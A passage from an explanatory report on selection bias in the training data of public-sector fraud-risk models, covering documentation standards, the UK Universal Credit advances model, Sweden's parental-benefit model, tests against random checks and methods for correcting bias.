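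The correction assumes that the selection ratio is the same for every kind of person. Here violators were on average 4.4 times as likely as compliant people to end up in the file. If that average combined a ratio of 2 for homeowners with a ratio of 8 for tenants, a score of 0.50 would mean a 33 percent chance of a violation for a homeowner and 11 percent for a tenant, but the correction would give both 19 percent. The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, so an agency that checks the top tenth would keep checking too many tenants.

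The correction also requires that half of the cases in the file with a score of 0.50 have a violation on record, that officials labelled the cases correctly, and that the random checks were drawn from the population the model will score. Chance also makes the corrected score uncertain. With 1,000 random checks, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 13 and 17 percent, which puts the corrected score between 0.16 and 0.21.

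Without the channel column, the file shows 4,350 violations in 10,000 rows, and an analyst cannot recover the 15 percent rate among random checks. Knowing only that 1,000 of the rows came from random checks would not help, because anywhere from none to all of those rows could be violations. A note giving the rate among random checks would be enough for this one correction. But an analyst who wants to find out whether tenants and homeowners have different ratios needs the column itself, and probably more random checks. If 100 of the 1,000 random checks were on tenants and 15 of those found a violation, the true rate for tenants could still be anywhere from about 8 to 22 percent.

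The log of campaigns matters for the same file. If the agency stopped following up tips the next year and changed nothing else, the recorded rate would fall from 43.5 to about 34 percent, and anyone without the log might conclude that people had become more honest.

### What the existing formats cover

The best-known format is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. It is a list of questions for a dataset's makers about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who will maintain it. One question covers the sampling strategy, including the sampling probabilities if the sample was random. An agency could list its selection channels in its answer, but this would describe the dataset as a whole rather than each row.

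Official statisticians document administrative records in a similar way. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, opens its guides with an overview that might include who produces the data, its primary use, how the producer collects it and whom it covers.

The UK government has its own format for documenting algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for government departments and for public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public, and recommended for the rest of the public sector, including local councils. UKAuthority's *GDS updates Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard* reports that a revised template from May 2025 separates the data used to develop a model from the data it receives in operation. This is useful because the selection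 problem lies in the development data.

The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), illustrates the form with an imaginary council that allocates secondary school places. Every applicant is in the council's data, so the example describes the data as representative "by definition". But an enforcement agency has labels only for the people it chose to check. The fields on data collection and representativeness have room to explain this, but an official who copies the example could easily leave it out.

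#### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10, which applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, goes further. The Act's list of these systems, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, includes those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is not obvious whether this wording covers a model that only picks claimants for review and leaves the decision to an official.

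As amended, the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to address the data's origin and original purpose, how they labelled and cleaned it, what they assume it measures, and any gaps in it. They must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which is essentially a feedback loop. The documentation rules in the European Commission's *Annex IV* call for datasheets that explain how the developer obtained and selected the training data.

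None of this is binding yet for the systems on that list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date to 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. National Law Review lists law enforcement among the affected uses. Systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If France's family-benefit score counts as high-risk and its design does not change significantly, it could run until August 2030 without meeting Article 10.

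| Field | Datasheets for Datasets | UK standard | Article 10 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection channel | Sampling strategy for the dataset | General field on data collection | How the developer obtained and selected the data |
| Random checks | Sampling probabilities | No field | No explicit requirement |
| Rules and campaigns by date | Collection period | No field | Original purpose of collection |
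| Decision on the label | How the makers labelled the data | No separate field | Labelling procedures and assumptions |
| Results overturned on appeal | Plans to correct errors | How to appeal | Data as free of errors as possible |
| Missing groups | Whether the sample is representative | Completeness and representativeness | Data gaps and representativeness |
| Earlier models | No specific question | No field | Outputs that influence later inputs |

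No format in the table requires an agency to record the selection channel for each row of its data, so an agency could complete all of them honestly and still be unable to rescale a score.

#### Data bias profiles

Ceccon and colleagues observe that most documentation formats are qualitative, and in 2025 they proposed adding a data bias profile, which consists of three measurements. An agency can calculate them from the dataset alone once it has defined an advantaged group *a* and a disadvantaged group *d*.

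- **Representation difference** is the share of the data that comes from group a minus the share from group d.
- **Separation difference** looks for wrong labels. The agency trains a model and measures how often it ranks a favourable case above an unfavourable one. Let A(a, d) be that frequency when the favourable case comes from group a and the unfavourable one from group d. The measure is ½ × [A(a, a) − A(d, d) + A(a, d) − A(d, a)]. It rises when the model has more trouble telling the disadvantaged group's cases apart.
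- **Proxy strength** measures how well a model can work out a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In tests with artificial errors, each measure mostly responded to the problem it was meant to detect. The exception, which matters for enforcement, was that wrong labels barely changed the separation difference on the COMPAS data, where the label is whether the records show that a person reoffended.

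The profile also has no thresholds for how much bias is too much, and Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that reflects real differences between groups. Tips and random checks can produce identical rows, as with groups A and B earlier, and the profile would then be identical too. The profile is a reasonable addition to a provenance record, particularly for spotting proxies, but it cannot replace the channel column.

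### The entry for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published under the UK standard in December 2025, describes a model that scores these requests for risk of fraud before the department pays. The department provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

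The entry has nine fields about the data used to develop the model. The department withheld eight of them, including those on what the data is, how much there is, how complete it is, and how the department collected and cleaned it. The ninth, on sensitive attributes, links to a separate fairness assessment. The department withheld 17 fields across the whole entry.

Staff review high-risk requests mixed with a random control group, and nobody tells them which are which or shows them a score. This is good practice, because a reviewer who saw a high score might look harder for fraud and so confirm it. Comparing the two groups also lets the department measure the model's performance.

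But the entry does not give the size of the control group or each request's chance of selection, which matters because the department calls the group a "stratified random sample". The target variable is "historic Advances outcome data", which could mean an official's refusal, a fraud proved later, or something else. The department retrains the model from time to time but does not state whether requests that an earlier version selected become training data. Someone who had to approve the model based on this entry could fill in only small parts of the provenance record.

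#### The dispute over secrecy

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relies on section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets public bodies withhold information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports the department's view that the withheld details could help people defraud it.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, replied that nobody can challenge these decisions properly. A person whose freedom of information request is refused can complain and have the refusal reviewed. The transparency standard uses the same exemptions but offers no such review, so departments risk "marking their own homework". The department cannot test for bias by race or gender because of how it designed its data systems, and Amnesty International argued in evidence to Parliament that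 it may have made its algorithms impossible to test for discrimination.

The department's argument is strongest for the model's features and threshold. If a fraudster knew that a particular kind of bank account raised the score, he could use another. It is much harder to see how knowing the number of rows in the data or how staff removed duplicates would help him. The case is less clear for the share of random checks, since a very low figure might reassure someone who had learned to look ordinary. In its own guidance, the government accepts that details can help people game a system, but advises that departments can usually manage this by limiting the detail they give. France's CNAF publishes its model's target and several of the variables it left out.

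The department has been secretive about less sensitive matters too. In January 2025 someone requested a list of the AI tools for which it planned to publish entries, and the department refused, saying it would publish the information in future. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) records that the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, ordered the department to release the list that September. He gave particular weight to the request being only for a list and to some of the tools already being in use. The case also suggests that a person could get around Selman's problem by requesting the withheld fields directly under the Act. The department would then have to defend each refusal to the Commissioner.

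#### Disclosure to an auditor

An agency can complete the full record, publish part of it, and give the complete version to an outside auditor on the day the model goes into use. The guidance already recommends completing an entry even when a body can publish none of it. The auditor's dated copy also stops the agency from revising its account to look better after a scandal.

An auditor may not need a copy of the data. The agency can keep the files on its own computers and run the auditor's code there, returning only counts by channel and group. For the example file above, a table with a few dozen cells would show whether tenants and homeowners have different selection ratios without revealing anything about the model's features. Some details also become less sensitive with time, so an agency could publish a campaign's dates and targets a year after it ends.

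Under the EU's amended rules, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, may request documentation from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises AI systems. If necessary, that authority must obtain it from the system's developer or user. The documents must be machine-readable and in accessible language. An equality body could therefore see information that the public cannot, if the agency wrote it down.

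### Whether agencies complete the forms, and who can refuse a model

Far more records seem to appear when there is a legal or political obligation to publish them. The UK standard dates from 2021 and attracted few entries while it was voluntary. Data in government's *Making the ATRS mandatory across government* (2025) describes a phased roll-out from March 2024, in which each organisation had to map its algorithmic tools. According to Trendall, the government had published 125 entries by April 2026, all but nine of them since the start of 2025. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that departments met their target of publishing entries by the end of 2025 for every eligible tool they had identified by March that year.

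The requirement does not cover police forces, and they have done much less. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request in September 2024 listed two entries for all of policing.

These figures count entries and do not measure their quality. The Universal Credit entry counts toward the total although most of its data section is blank. A useful survey would count how many of the published entries for enforcement models explain who was in the training data and how they got there. Lack of time to write the entries is probably not the main obstacle, since the guidance estimates that a team needs three to five hours per entry once it has the information. But recovering selection channels from old case files could take months, which is a strong reason to record them as cases open.

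A complete record can also go unread, just as Rotterdam never ran its own script for spotting over-represented groups. A provenance record can affect a decision only if someone has the power to refuse the model because of what the record contains. Under the UK guidance, as quoted in the ICO's decision, an entry needs clearance from at least the team that runs the tool, the senior official responsible for it and the press office. All of them work for the organisation that wants to use the model, and none has to be able to judge a sampling problem.

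Budget approval is a better time to ask for the provenance record. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, a page of UK government guidance, already tells teams that go through spending control to explain how they are meeting the commitment to publish an entry. An approver could also ask for the provenance record and withhold the money if it is inadequate. The grounds for refusal should be fixed before anyone sees the model's results, when there is less pressure to make an exception. They might include a large share of cases with an unknown channel, no random checks in the past year, or labels that rest mainly on unanswered letters.

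## Testing the model against random checks

Developers usually judge a model on a test set of past cases that they keep out of the training data. If officials chose those cases on suspicion, the test set has the same distortion as the training data, and a model that has learned the distortion will pass. Rotterdam tested its welfare model this way and concluded that it was 50 percent better than random selection.

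In the earlier example, 20 percent of people in both group A and group B commit a violation, but officials checked A only on tips and B at random. Half of A's checked cases and 20 percent of B's have a violation, so the model gives A's members an average score of 0.50 and B's members 0.20. A test set from the same file has the same violation rates, so the scores look exactly right. If officials checked 1,000 members of A at random, they would find about 200 violations where the model predicted 500.

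Random checks provide an independent standard because chance decides who is checked. The agency draws people at random from everyone the model would score, runs the model on them, and checks them all in the same way without showing staff the scores. It can then work out, for each group, how many compliant people the model would have flagged and how many violators it would have missed. Developers must keep these cases out of the training data, because testing a model on cases it was trained on can overstate its accuracy.

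An agency that already checks everyone its model flags can draw most of its random checks from the people the model did not flag. In the first risk-score example, the model flagged 500 of 10,000 benefit recipients and missed 80 who had committed fraud. If the agency checked 950 of the 9,500 unflagged recipients at random and found 8 who had committed fraud, it would correctly estimate that the model had missed 80. But because the estimate would rest on only 8 cases, the agency could not tell whether the true number was 80 or some other number plausibly between about 35 and 155.

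### How many random checks a test needs

Suppose an agency wants to know whether two groups, with violation rates of 15 and 20 percent, really differ. By convention, a test should report a difference that does not exist no more than 5 percent of the time (the significance level) and detect a real one at least 80 percent of the time (its power). For true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of random checks needed in each group is

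n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.15 and 0.20, this gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900.

| Rates to tell apart | Random checks per group |
|---|---|
| Violation rates of 15% and 25% | About 250 |
| Violation rates of 15% and 20% | About 900 |
| Violation rates of 15% and 17% | About 5,300 |
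| False positive rates of 4% and 6% | About 2,200 |

The last row needs more checks than you might expect from its gap because only people without a violation count towards a false positive rate. The calculation for that row assumes that 15 percent of each group has a violation.

Checking 900 people in each of two groups takes 1,800 checks, and about 1,500 of those people would have done nothing wrong. Rotterdam investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 people a year in total, so a city of that size would have to combine several years of random checks, during which rules and behaviour would change. A smaller sample is still useful, since 250 checks per group would usually reveal a gap of ten percentage points. But it cannot show that the two groups are the same, so an agency that finds "no significant difference" should state how large a difference its sample could have detected.

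### The Swedish parental-benefit model

Swedish parents who stay home with a sick child can claim temporary parental benefit. The Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to choose some of these claims for investigation. In 2018 its supervisory authority, ISF, concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment", and the agency rejected the finding. The agency later refused to give Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet the data behind ISF's conclusion, but ISF released it.

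The data covers 6,129 people investigated in 2017 and the result of each investigation. The agency picked 1,047 of them at random, and the model selected the other 5,082. The journalists used the random cases to estimate the make-up of all 977,730 applicants and how often each group made mistakes. For example, 43.94 percent of the random cases were men, which implies about 430,000 male applicants. They could then compare each group's chance of selection, its false positive rate and the model's precision.

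| Groups compared | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | More than 1.5 times | More than 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign with Swedish background | Almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No university degree with degree | 3.31 times | More than 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Below with above median income | 2.97 times | More than 3 times | 1.09 times |

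A person has a foreign background here if they, or both of their parents, were born abroad. A violation is any mistake in the application, deliberate or not. The model was also more likely to miss mistakes by men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and higher earners.

The model was more precise for people of foreign background but still wrongly flagged far more of them. An example with invented counts, but ratios similar to the real ones, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model flags 100 of 10,000 applicants with a Swedish background, and 25 of those flagged have made a mistake. It also flags 250 of 10,000 applicants with a foreign background, and 75 of those have made a mistake. Its precision is 25 percent for the Swedish group and 30 percent for the foreign group, but it wrongly flags 75 people with a Swedish background and 175 with a foreign background.

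People disagree about which measure should count, and the measures often cannot all be equal across groups. An agency could defend the figures for background, education and income on the grounds that its investigators found mistakes more often in the groups the model flagged more. It could not defend the figures for women this way, because they were more likely to be selected and to be wrongly flagged, yet investigations of them found mistakes less often.

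Lighthouse Reports adds that women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. This evidence is weaker because the sample contained only about 460 men and 590 women. If around a fifth of applications have a mistake, a sample that size can reliably detect only a gap of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed a somewhat higher rate among women. The lower precision for women supports the same conclusion and does not depend on the random cases.

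The figures also have limits that no statistical test can remove. They cover 2017, and the agency refused to release later ones. The journalists had five separate breakdowns of the same cases but could not link them, so they could not examine combined groups such as women of foreign background. They also did not have the model, so they could not tell what produced the differences. The model selected only about half a percent of applicants, so any one person was unlikely to be wrongly selected, even in the groups it flagged most.

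#### The agency's own fairness test

After ISF's report, the agency designed a procedure for checking equal treatment. The agency first compares a group's share of the random cases with its share of the cases the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. The agency tests further only if the group fails, by comparing its share of the selected cases with its share of the selected cases that turned out to have a mistake. This second test allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. If the group fails this too, a unit in the legal department decides whether to use the model anyway.

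The model passed when the journalists applied the procedure to the 2017 data. The results for only one group, people with higher education, failed the first comparison, because the group's share had halved, and they passed the next one.

The limits are very wide. Men made up 44 percent of the random cases, so the model could have cut their share to just over 22 percent of the cases it selected and still passed the test. It would then have selected about three and a half women for every man, and a woman's chance of selection would have been almost 2.8 times a man's.

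The comparison of selected cases with mistakes is even more lenient, especially for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 8 percent of the people the model selects, and no one selected from that group has made a mistake. The group's share of the mistakes is zero, so the difference is 8 points and the model passes. The model would also pass if a group made up 20 percent of the selections but only 10 percent of the mistakes, even though it would be less than half as precise for that group as for everyone else. Comparing precision directly between groups would reveal both problems.

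#### The agency's reply and the end of the model

The agency did not dispute the journalists' findings or method. It replied that being wrongly selected for investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. When the journalists asked why it had an equal-treatment procedure if investigation did no harm, it answered only that the procedure was "appropriate". It also said that its models were more accurate than random selection and that banks, insurers and shops commonly use risk-based checks.

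IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, opened an inquiry in June 2025. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the agency told IMY on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing it meant to examine had ended, and did not rule on whether the model had been lawful.

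The agency said in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It also said that it now receives absence data from employers, which it expects to be reasonably accurate. An employer's record that a parent was at work on a day of claimed leave is direct evidence about that claim, whereas a risk score relies on resemblance to other people's claims. The new data could still contain errors, for instance if some employers report absences late, so it should also be tested on random cases.

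### The Universal Credit advances model

Britain's model for scoring requests for Universal Credit advances includes a form of random check in its daily use, because staff review control cases alongside high-risk requests without knowing which are which. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, staff found fraud 2.9 times as often in the requests the model flagged as in the control sample.

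That sample is described as combining random low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which is ambiguous. If this meant half of each, the control sample's fraud rate would have to be at least half the high-risk rate, and the model could never look more than twice as effective. Perhaps the department drew the same percentage from each category, which would make the sample representative of all scored requests. The meaning of the 2.9 depends on which method the department used.

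The department also does not publish the hit rate itself. It estimates fraud and error in advances at between zero and £60 million a year, or up to 7.5 percent of the money advanced. If 7.5 percent of requests were fraudulent, a hit rate 2.9 times as high would be about 22 percent, so nearly four in five of the people flagged would have made a legitimate request. If fraud were less common, that proportion would be higher.

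#### Differences by age, nationality and household

For each group, the assessment reports how likely the model was to refer a request to staff and how likely staff were to refuse a referred request. It calls a referral correct if staff refused the request.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
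| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 times | 1.22 times |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 times | 0.23 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

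People over 65 account for only 0.1 percent of the data, so their figures are unreliable. The model referred 55- to 65-year-olds far more often and was right less often, which is more worrying and resembles the result for Swedish women. The problem may not have been new, since UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department was already analysing fairness weekly because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants.

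The department treats a result as good if both figures lie on the same side of 1. The result for couples meets this rule despite having one of the largest gaps in the table. The model referred couples almost as often as single people, but staff refused couples' requests only about a quarter as often. The department would have seen this gap if it had also compared the sizes of the two figures.

Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, yet legitimate non-UK applicants were still roughly 2.3 times as likely to be referred. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) closes an inquiry by the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK. After the department showed it classified information, the IMA was satisfied that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor and that the safeguards work.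 That is useful evidence about the model's inputs, but other inputs can be linked to nationality, as the age of citizen numbers was in the Dutch benefits model, and the difference in referrals still needs an explanation.

Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that the department could test. It asks claimants optional questions about the others, but analyses the answers only if at least 70 percent of a group responds. Too few of the people flagged had done so. Low response is a fair reason to distrust the figures, but the department could have tried other methods, such as a follow-up survey of the control sample and an equal number of referred claimants, or estimates based on names, which Elzayn and colleagues used for US taxpayers.

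#### Savings and later assessments

The department decided to keep using the model and retrain it. The case for this depends partly on how much money the model saves. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's top official, Schofield (2025) puts the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. Trendall asked whether the savings exceeded the model's cost, and the department did not say. Schofield credits the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud, but does not estimate how much of that was due to the model.

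Schofield also writes that the department has no formal random enquiry programme for advances and so cannot say what proportion of requests are fraudulent. Yet a control sample with known chances of selection would provide that estimate, so either the sample is too small or the department has not used it for this purpose.

On 10 July, DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) gave Parliament's Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published it on 3 September. To judge the retrained model, MPs would need the number of control cases, the share in which staff found fraud, and new figures for older claimants, couples and non-UK nationals.

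### Choosing claims for case reviews

The department is now preparing to use models on a larger scale. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one model in use and four in development or testing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that one model under test identifies existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. Staff will make all the decisions.

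In October, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. That answer could be true without covering either system, because a check on an advance request or a case review need not count as a fraud investigation.

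Case reviews affect many more people than refused advances do. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that around 6,000 staff were working on case reviews by March 2025 and had reviewed 1.15 million claims, saving an estimated £581 million. Even a small difference in how often the model selects people from two groups could therefore mean thousands of extra reviews for one group.

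This model should also be easier to test. The department already checks a random sample of Universal Credit claims to estimate fraud and error. The latest estimate, in the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), is that 8.5 percent of spending on the benefit was overpaid. The department could run the new model on the sampled claims and see which it would have selected, without checking any more claimants. It would have to do this before deciding to use the model widely, and confirm that none of the sampled claims were in the training data.

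### When the reviewer's decision counts as the truth

Choosing people at random keeps suspicion from influencing who is checked, but it doesn't affect what the official concludes. Both the Swedish and the British tests are scored as if that conclusion were true. In Britain, a referral counts as "correct" if a member of staff refused the advance. Staff might refuse because they found a false identity, or because a genuine applicant could not produce a document in time.

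Suppose 20 percent of the people in each of two groups have a violation, and reviewers find 90 percent of those violations in both groups. Reviewers also wrongly record a violation for 5 percent of compliant people in the first group and 15 percent in the second, perhaps because people in the second group struggle with the forms. The recorded violation rates are then 22 and 30 percent. More random checks would only measure this false difference more precisely. A model trained on the reviewers' decisions would learn the same false difference, so testing it against the random checks would wrongly make it look accurate.

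Even well-informed people disagree about such labels. When claimants fail to declare income from another benefit, the department sometimes records this as claimant error. The head of the National Audit Office has objected since 2018–19 that the error is the department's, because its own records show what other benefits it pays. The disputed category was worth £62 million in 2025–26. A model trained to predict claimant error would treat the same file as an example of it only if the department had labelled it that way.

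The Swedish agency's fraud figures depend even more on a definition. Caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 percent of a random sample of applications. They did not investigate intent, but the agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, and so classified nearly a quarter of the mistakes as deliberate. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a four-day threshold would have cut that share to just over 6 percent. Court outcomes are a partial check. Of 1,054 suspected frauds for which prosecutors reported an outcome in 2023, 166 ended in a conviction and 83 in a plea bargain. Some of the other suspects may also have committed fraud, which is hard to prove, but these figures give little support for treating an investigator's suspicion as fact.

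Ugale (2026) warns in *Bias in the Loop* that examiners rely too much on risk scores and also look for familiar patterns of fraud. Hiding the score from reviewers, as the British department does, addresses only the first problem. A reviewer who believes that young men invent addresses will question a young man's address whether or not a model flagged him, and any resulting refusal enters the "historic Advances outcome data" on which the department trains its model.

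An agency can measure how reliable its labels are before testing anything against them. Two reviewers can independently decide the same random sample of cases, with names and nationality hidden from one of them where the rules allow. If they disagree on one case in ten, the agency cannot trust a five-point difference between groups.

### Whether human review makes unequal flagging harmless

The Swedish agency argues that nobody loses anything until a person decides, and many checks are indeed brief. In Britain, the median legitimate advance that the model flagged arrived one day later than an unflagged one, the same delay that other fraud controls cause. The department argues that the alternative is to demand evidence from everybody, which would inconvenience far more people. If a check delays a compliant person by one day, checking some groups more often than others is a real but fairly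 small unfairness.

Reviewers can also correct the model's mistakes, but they do not usually correct the inequality between groups. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 compliant people, and the model flags 100 in one and 240 in the other, the same ratio as for background in Sweden. If reviewers wrongly uphold 5 percent of the flags, 5 people in one group and 12 in the other lose money they were owed. The review has prevented most of the harm, but the ratio is still 2.4. The inequality would disappear only if reviewers had a lower error rate for the group flagged more often, and neither agency has published evidence that they do. Reviewers also cannot catch the mistakes by men and high earners that the Swedish model missed, because those files never reached them.

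The burden of a check also varies widely. Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes Swedish parents left without money for essentials, and benefit payments delayed during invasive investigations. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant blames repeated case reviews for severe harm and says the department knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her account is a reason not to assume that the one-day delay for advances applies to case reviews, though it cannot show how common such harm is or whether software played any part in choosing her claim.

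Even for advances, where the median wait was one day, up to half of the approved requests could have taken longer, some of them much longer. The median also leaves out legitimate applicants whom staff refused by mistake. They can apply again, but that delays money they needed before their first payment. An agency that relies on human review as its safeguard could publish how long the slowest tenth of payments took and how many refusals it later reversed, for each group it can test.

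## Correcting the model and running a pilot

When a test finds that a model treats one group worse than another, developers can change the information it receives, the weight of each training case, or the score at which it flags people. They can also change whom the agency checks, so that the next version learns from better data. None of these changes fixes a badly chosen target, meaning the outcome the model is trained to predict. Each also assumes something about why the groups differ, and a wrong assumption can create a new bias.

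### Removing attributes

The simplest correction is to remove fields such as gender or nationality from the model's inputs. This usually fails because the remaining fields reveal the same information, as language skills did in Rotterdam. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) gives the example of a model that flags people who often pay in cash as possible money launderers. Everyday cash payments are more common in some cultures, so the model treats people differently by background even without a field for it.

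Removing every such proxy is rarely practical, because many of them also help predict violations. An agency that deletes the attribute from its records can no longer test for a gap, so it is better to withhold the attribute from the model and keep it for testing.

The Dutch research organisation TNO helped write a voluntary guideline for public bodies that profile citizens, which the standards body NEN published in 2026. One of its minimum requirements is a test of demographic parity. If 10 percent of the population has a migration background, about 10 percent of the people the model selects should too. An agency must justify any significant deviation or revise its approach. Because the test doesn't use outcomes, selective labels cannot distort it, but it also cannot show whether the people selected had done anything wrong.

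### Reweighting the training cases

Reweighting makes some training cases count for more and others for less, until the recorded violation rate is the same in every group. A common formula gives each case the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Suppose a file holds 1,000 past investigations, and 53 percent of them found a violation. The figures are invented.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
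|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, violation | 270 | 1.18 | 318 |
| Group A, no violation | 330 | 0.85 | 282 |
| Group B, violation | 260 | 0.82 | 212 |
| Group B, no violation | 140 | 1.34 | 188 |

Before weighting, 45 percent of A's cases and 65 percent of B's had a violation. After weighting, the figure is 53 percent for both, so group membership, or a proxy for it, no longer helps the model predict the label.

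Reweighting assumes that the gap between 45 and 65 percent is an error, or that the agency should ignore it. It moves the model closer to the truth if officials recorded too many violations in group B, but further away if B's members really did make more mistakes. It also changes only the balance between the groups the developers chose, so women in group B, or parents in either group, may end up worse off.

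### Setting thresholds by group

An agency can keep the same model but set a different flagging threshold for each group. If a threshold of 0.56 flags 10 percent of compliant people in one group and 20 percent in another, raising it to 0.65 for the second group might lower that group's rate to 10 percent. The agency would then check someone with a score of 0.60 if they were in the first group but not if they were in the second.

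Setting a separate threshold for each group to equalise false positive rates requires knowing each person's group when deciding whether to check them, which can be unlawful. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, note that some people think US courts should treat any algorithm that uses a protected attribute as possible intentional discrimination. The agency also needs to know who was compliant. If its compliance labels are wrong, the actual false positive rates can still differ between groups.

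Before treating groups differently, developers can look for another model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap between them. In US employment cases, a claimant can win by proving that the employer could have used such a model. Cen and colleagues estimate the smallest gap possible at each level of accuracy by training as few as seven small models. They tested this method on synthetic data. They also measure accuracy against recorded labels, so an enforcement agency using the method would still have to trust its records.

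### Reserving checks for random draws

The other corrections use only the cases an agency already has. An agency that selects part of each year's checks at random also gets cases that no official or model had flagged. However, staff then spend time checking people who are mostly compliant, and opponents of random audits have long objected to the burden on the people audited.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used IRS data to look for a way to reduce this cost. The IRS runs about 15,000 random research audits a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and separate audits to collect that tax. The researchers asked whether one set of audits could do both. Their method, adaptive bin sampling, has five steps.

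1. A random forest predicts how much tax an audit of each return would recover.
2. The method can reserve some audits for the returns with the highest predictions.
3. It sorts returns into bins by predicted risk and gives riskier bins a higher chance of selection. A setting controls how much higher.
4. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin and then picks a return at random within that bin.
5. To estimate average underreporting among all taxpayers, it weights each result by 1 divided by that return's chance of selection.

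The researchers tested this on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population. Each method could pick 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. It received the results a year late, and all its picks in the first two years were random. They repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

| Method | Tax found over nine years | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits finding less than $200 |
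|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random share only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
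| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Auditing only the taxpayers with the highest predictions found the most money, though the difference from the other targeted methods was within the margin of error. It also gave the least accurate estimates for taxpayers as a whole. According to Henderson and colleagues, making even a tenth of the audits random cut that error by more than half. This result should encourage agencies that fear random audits will drastically reduce the money they find.

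Pure targeting may not work as well at other agencies. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it produced information about ordinary tax returns partly by accident, because its predictions were often wrong and the returns it chose from were a random sample. A welfare office that starts with years of tips has neither advantage.

Adaptive bins removed nearly all the average error, but any single estimate could still be far off. The estimates had a spread of 24.5 percent, so roughly one in three would miss by more than that. More audits would narrow the spread. In 2024, GAO reported that the IRS was piloting a similar approach, using AI to choose the sample for its research audits.

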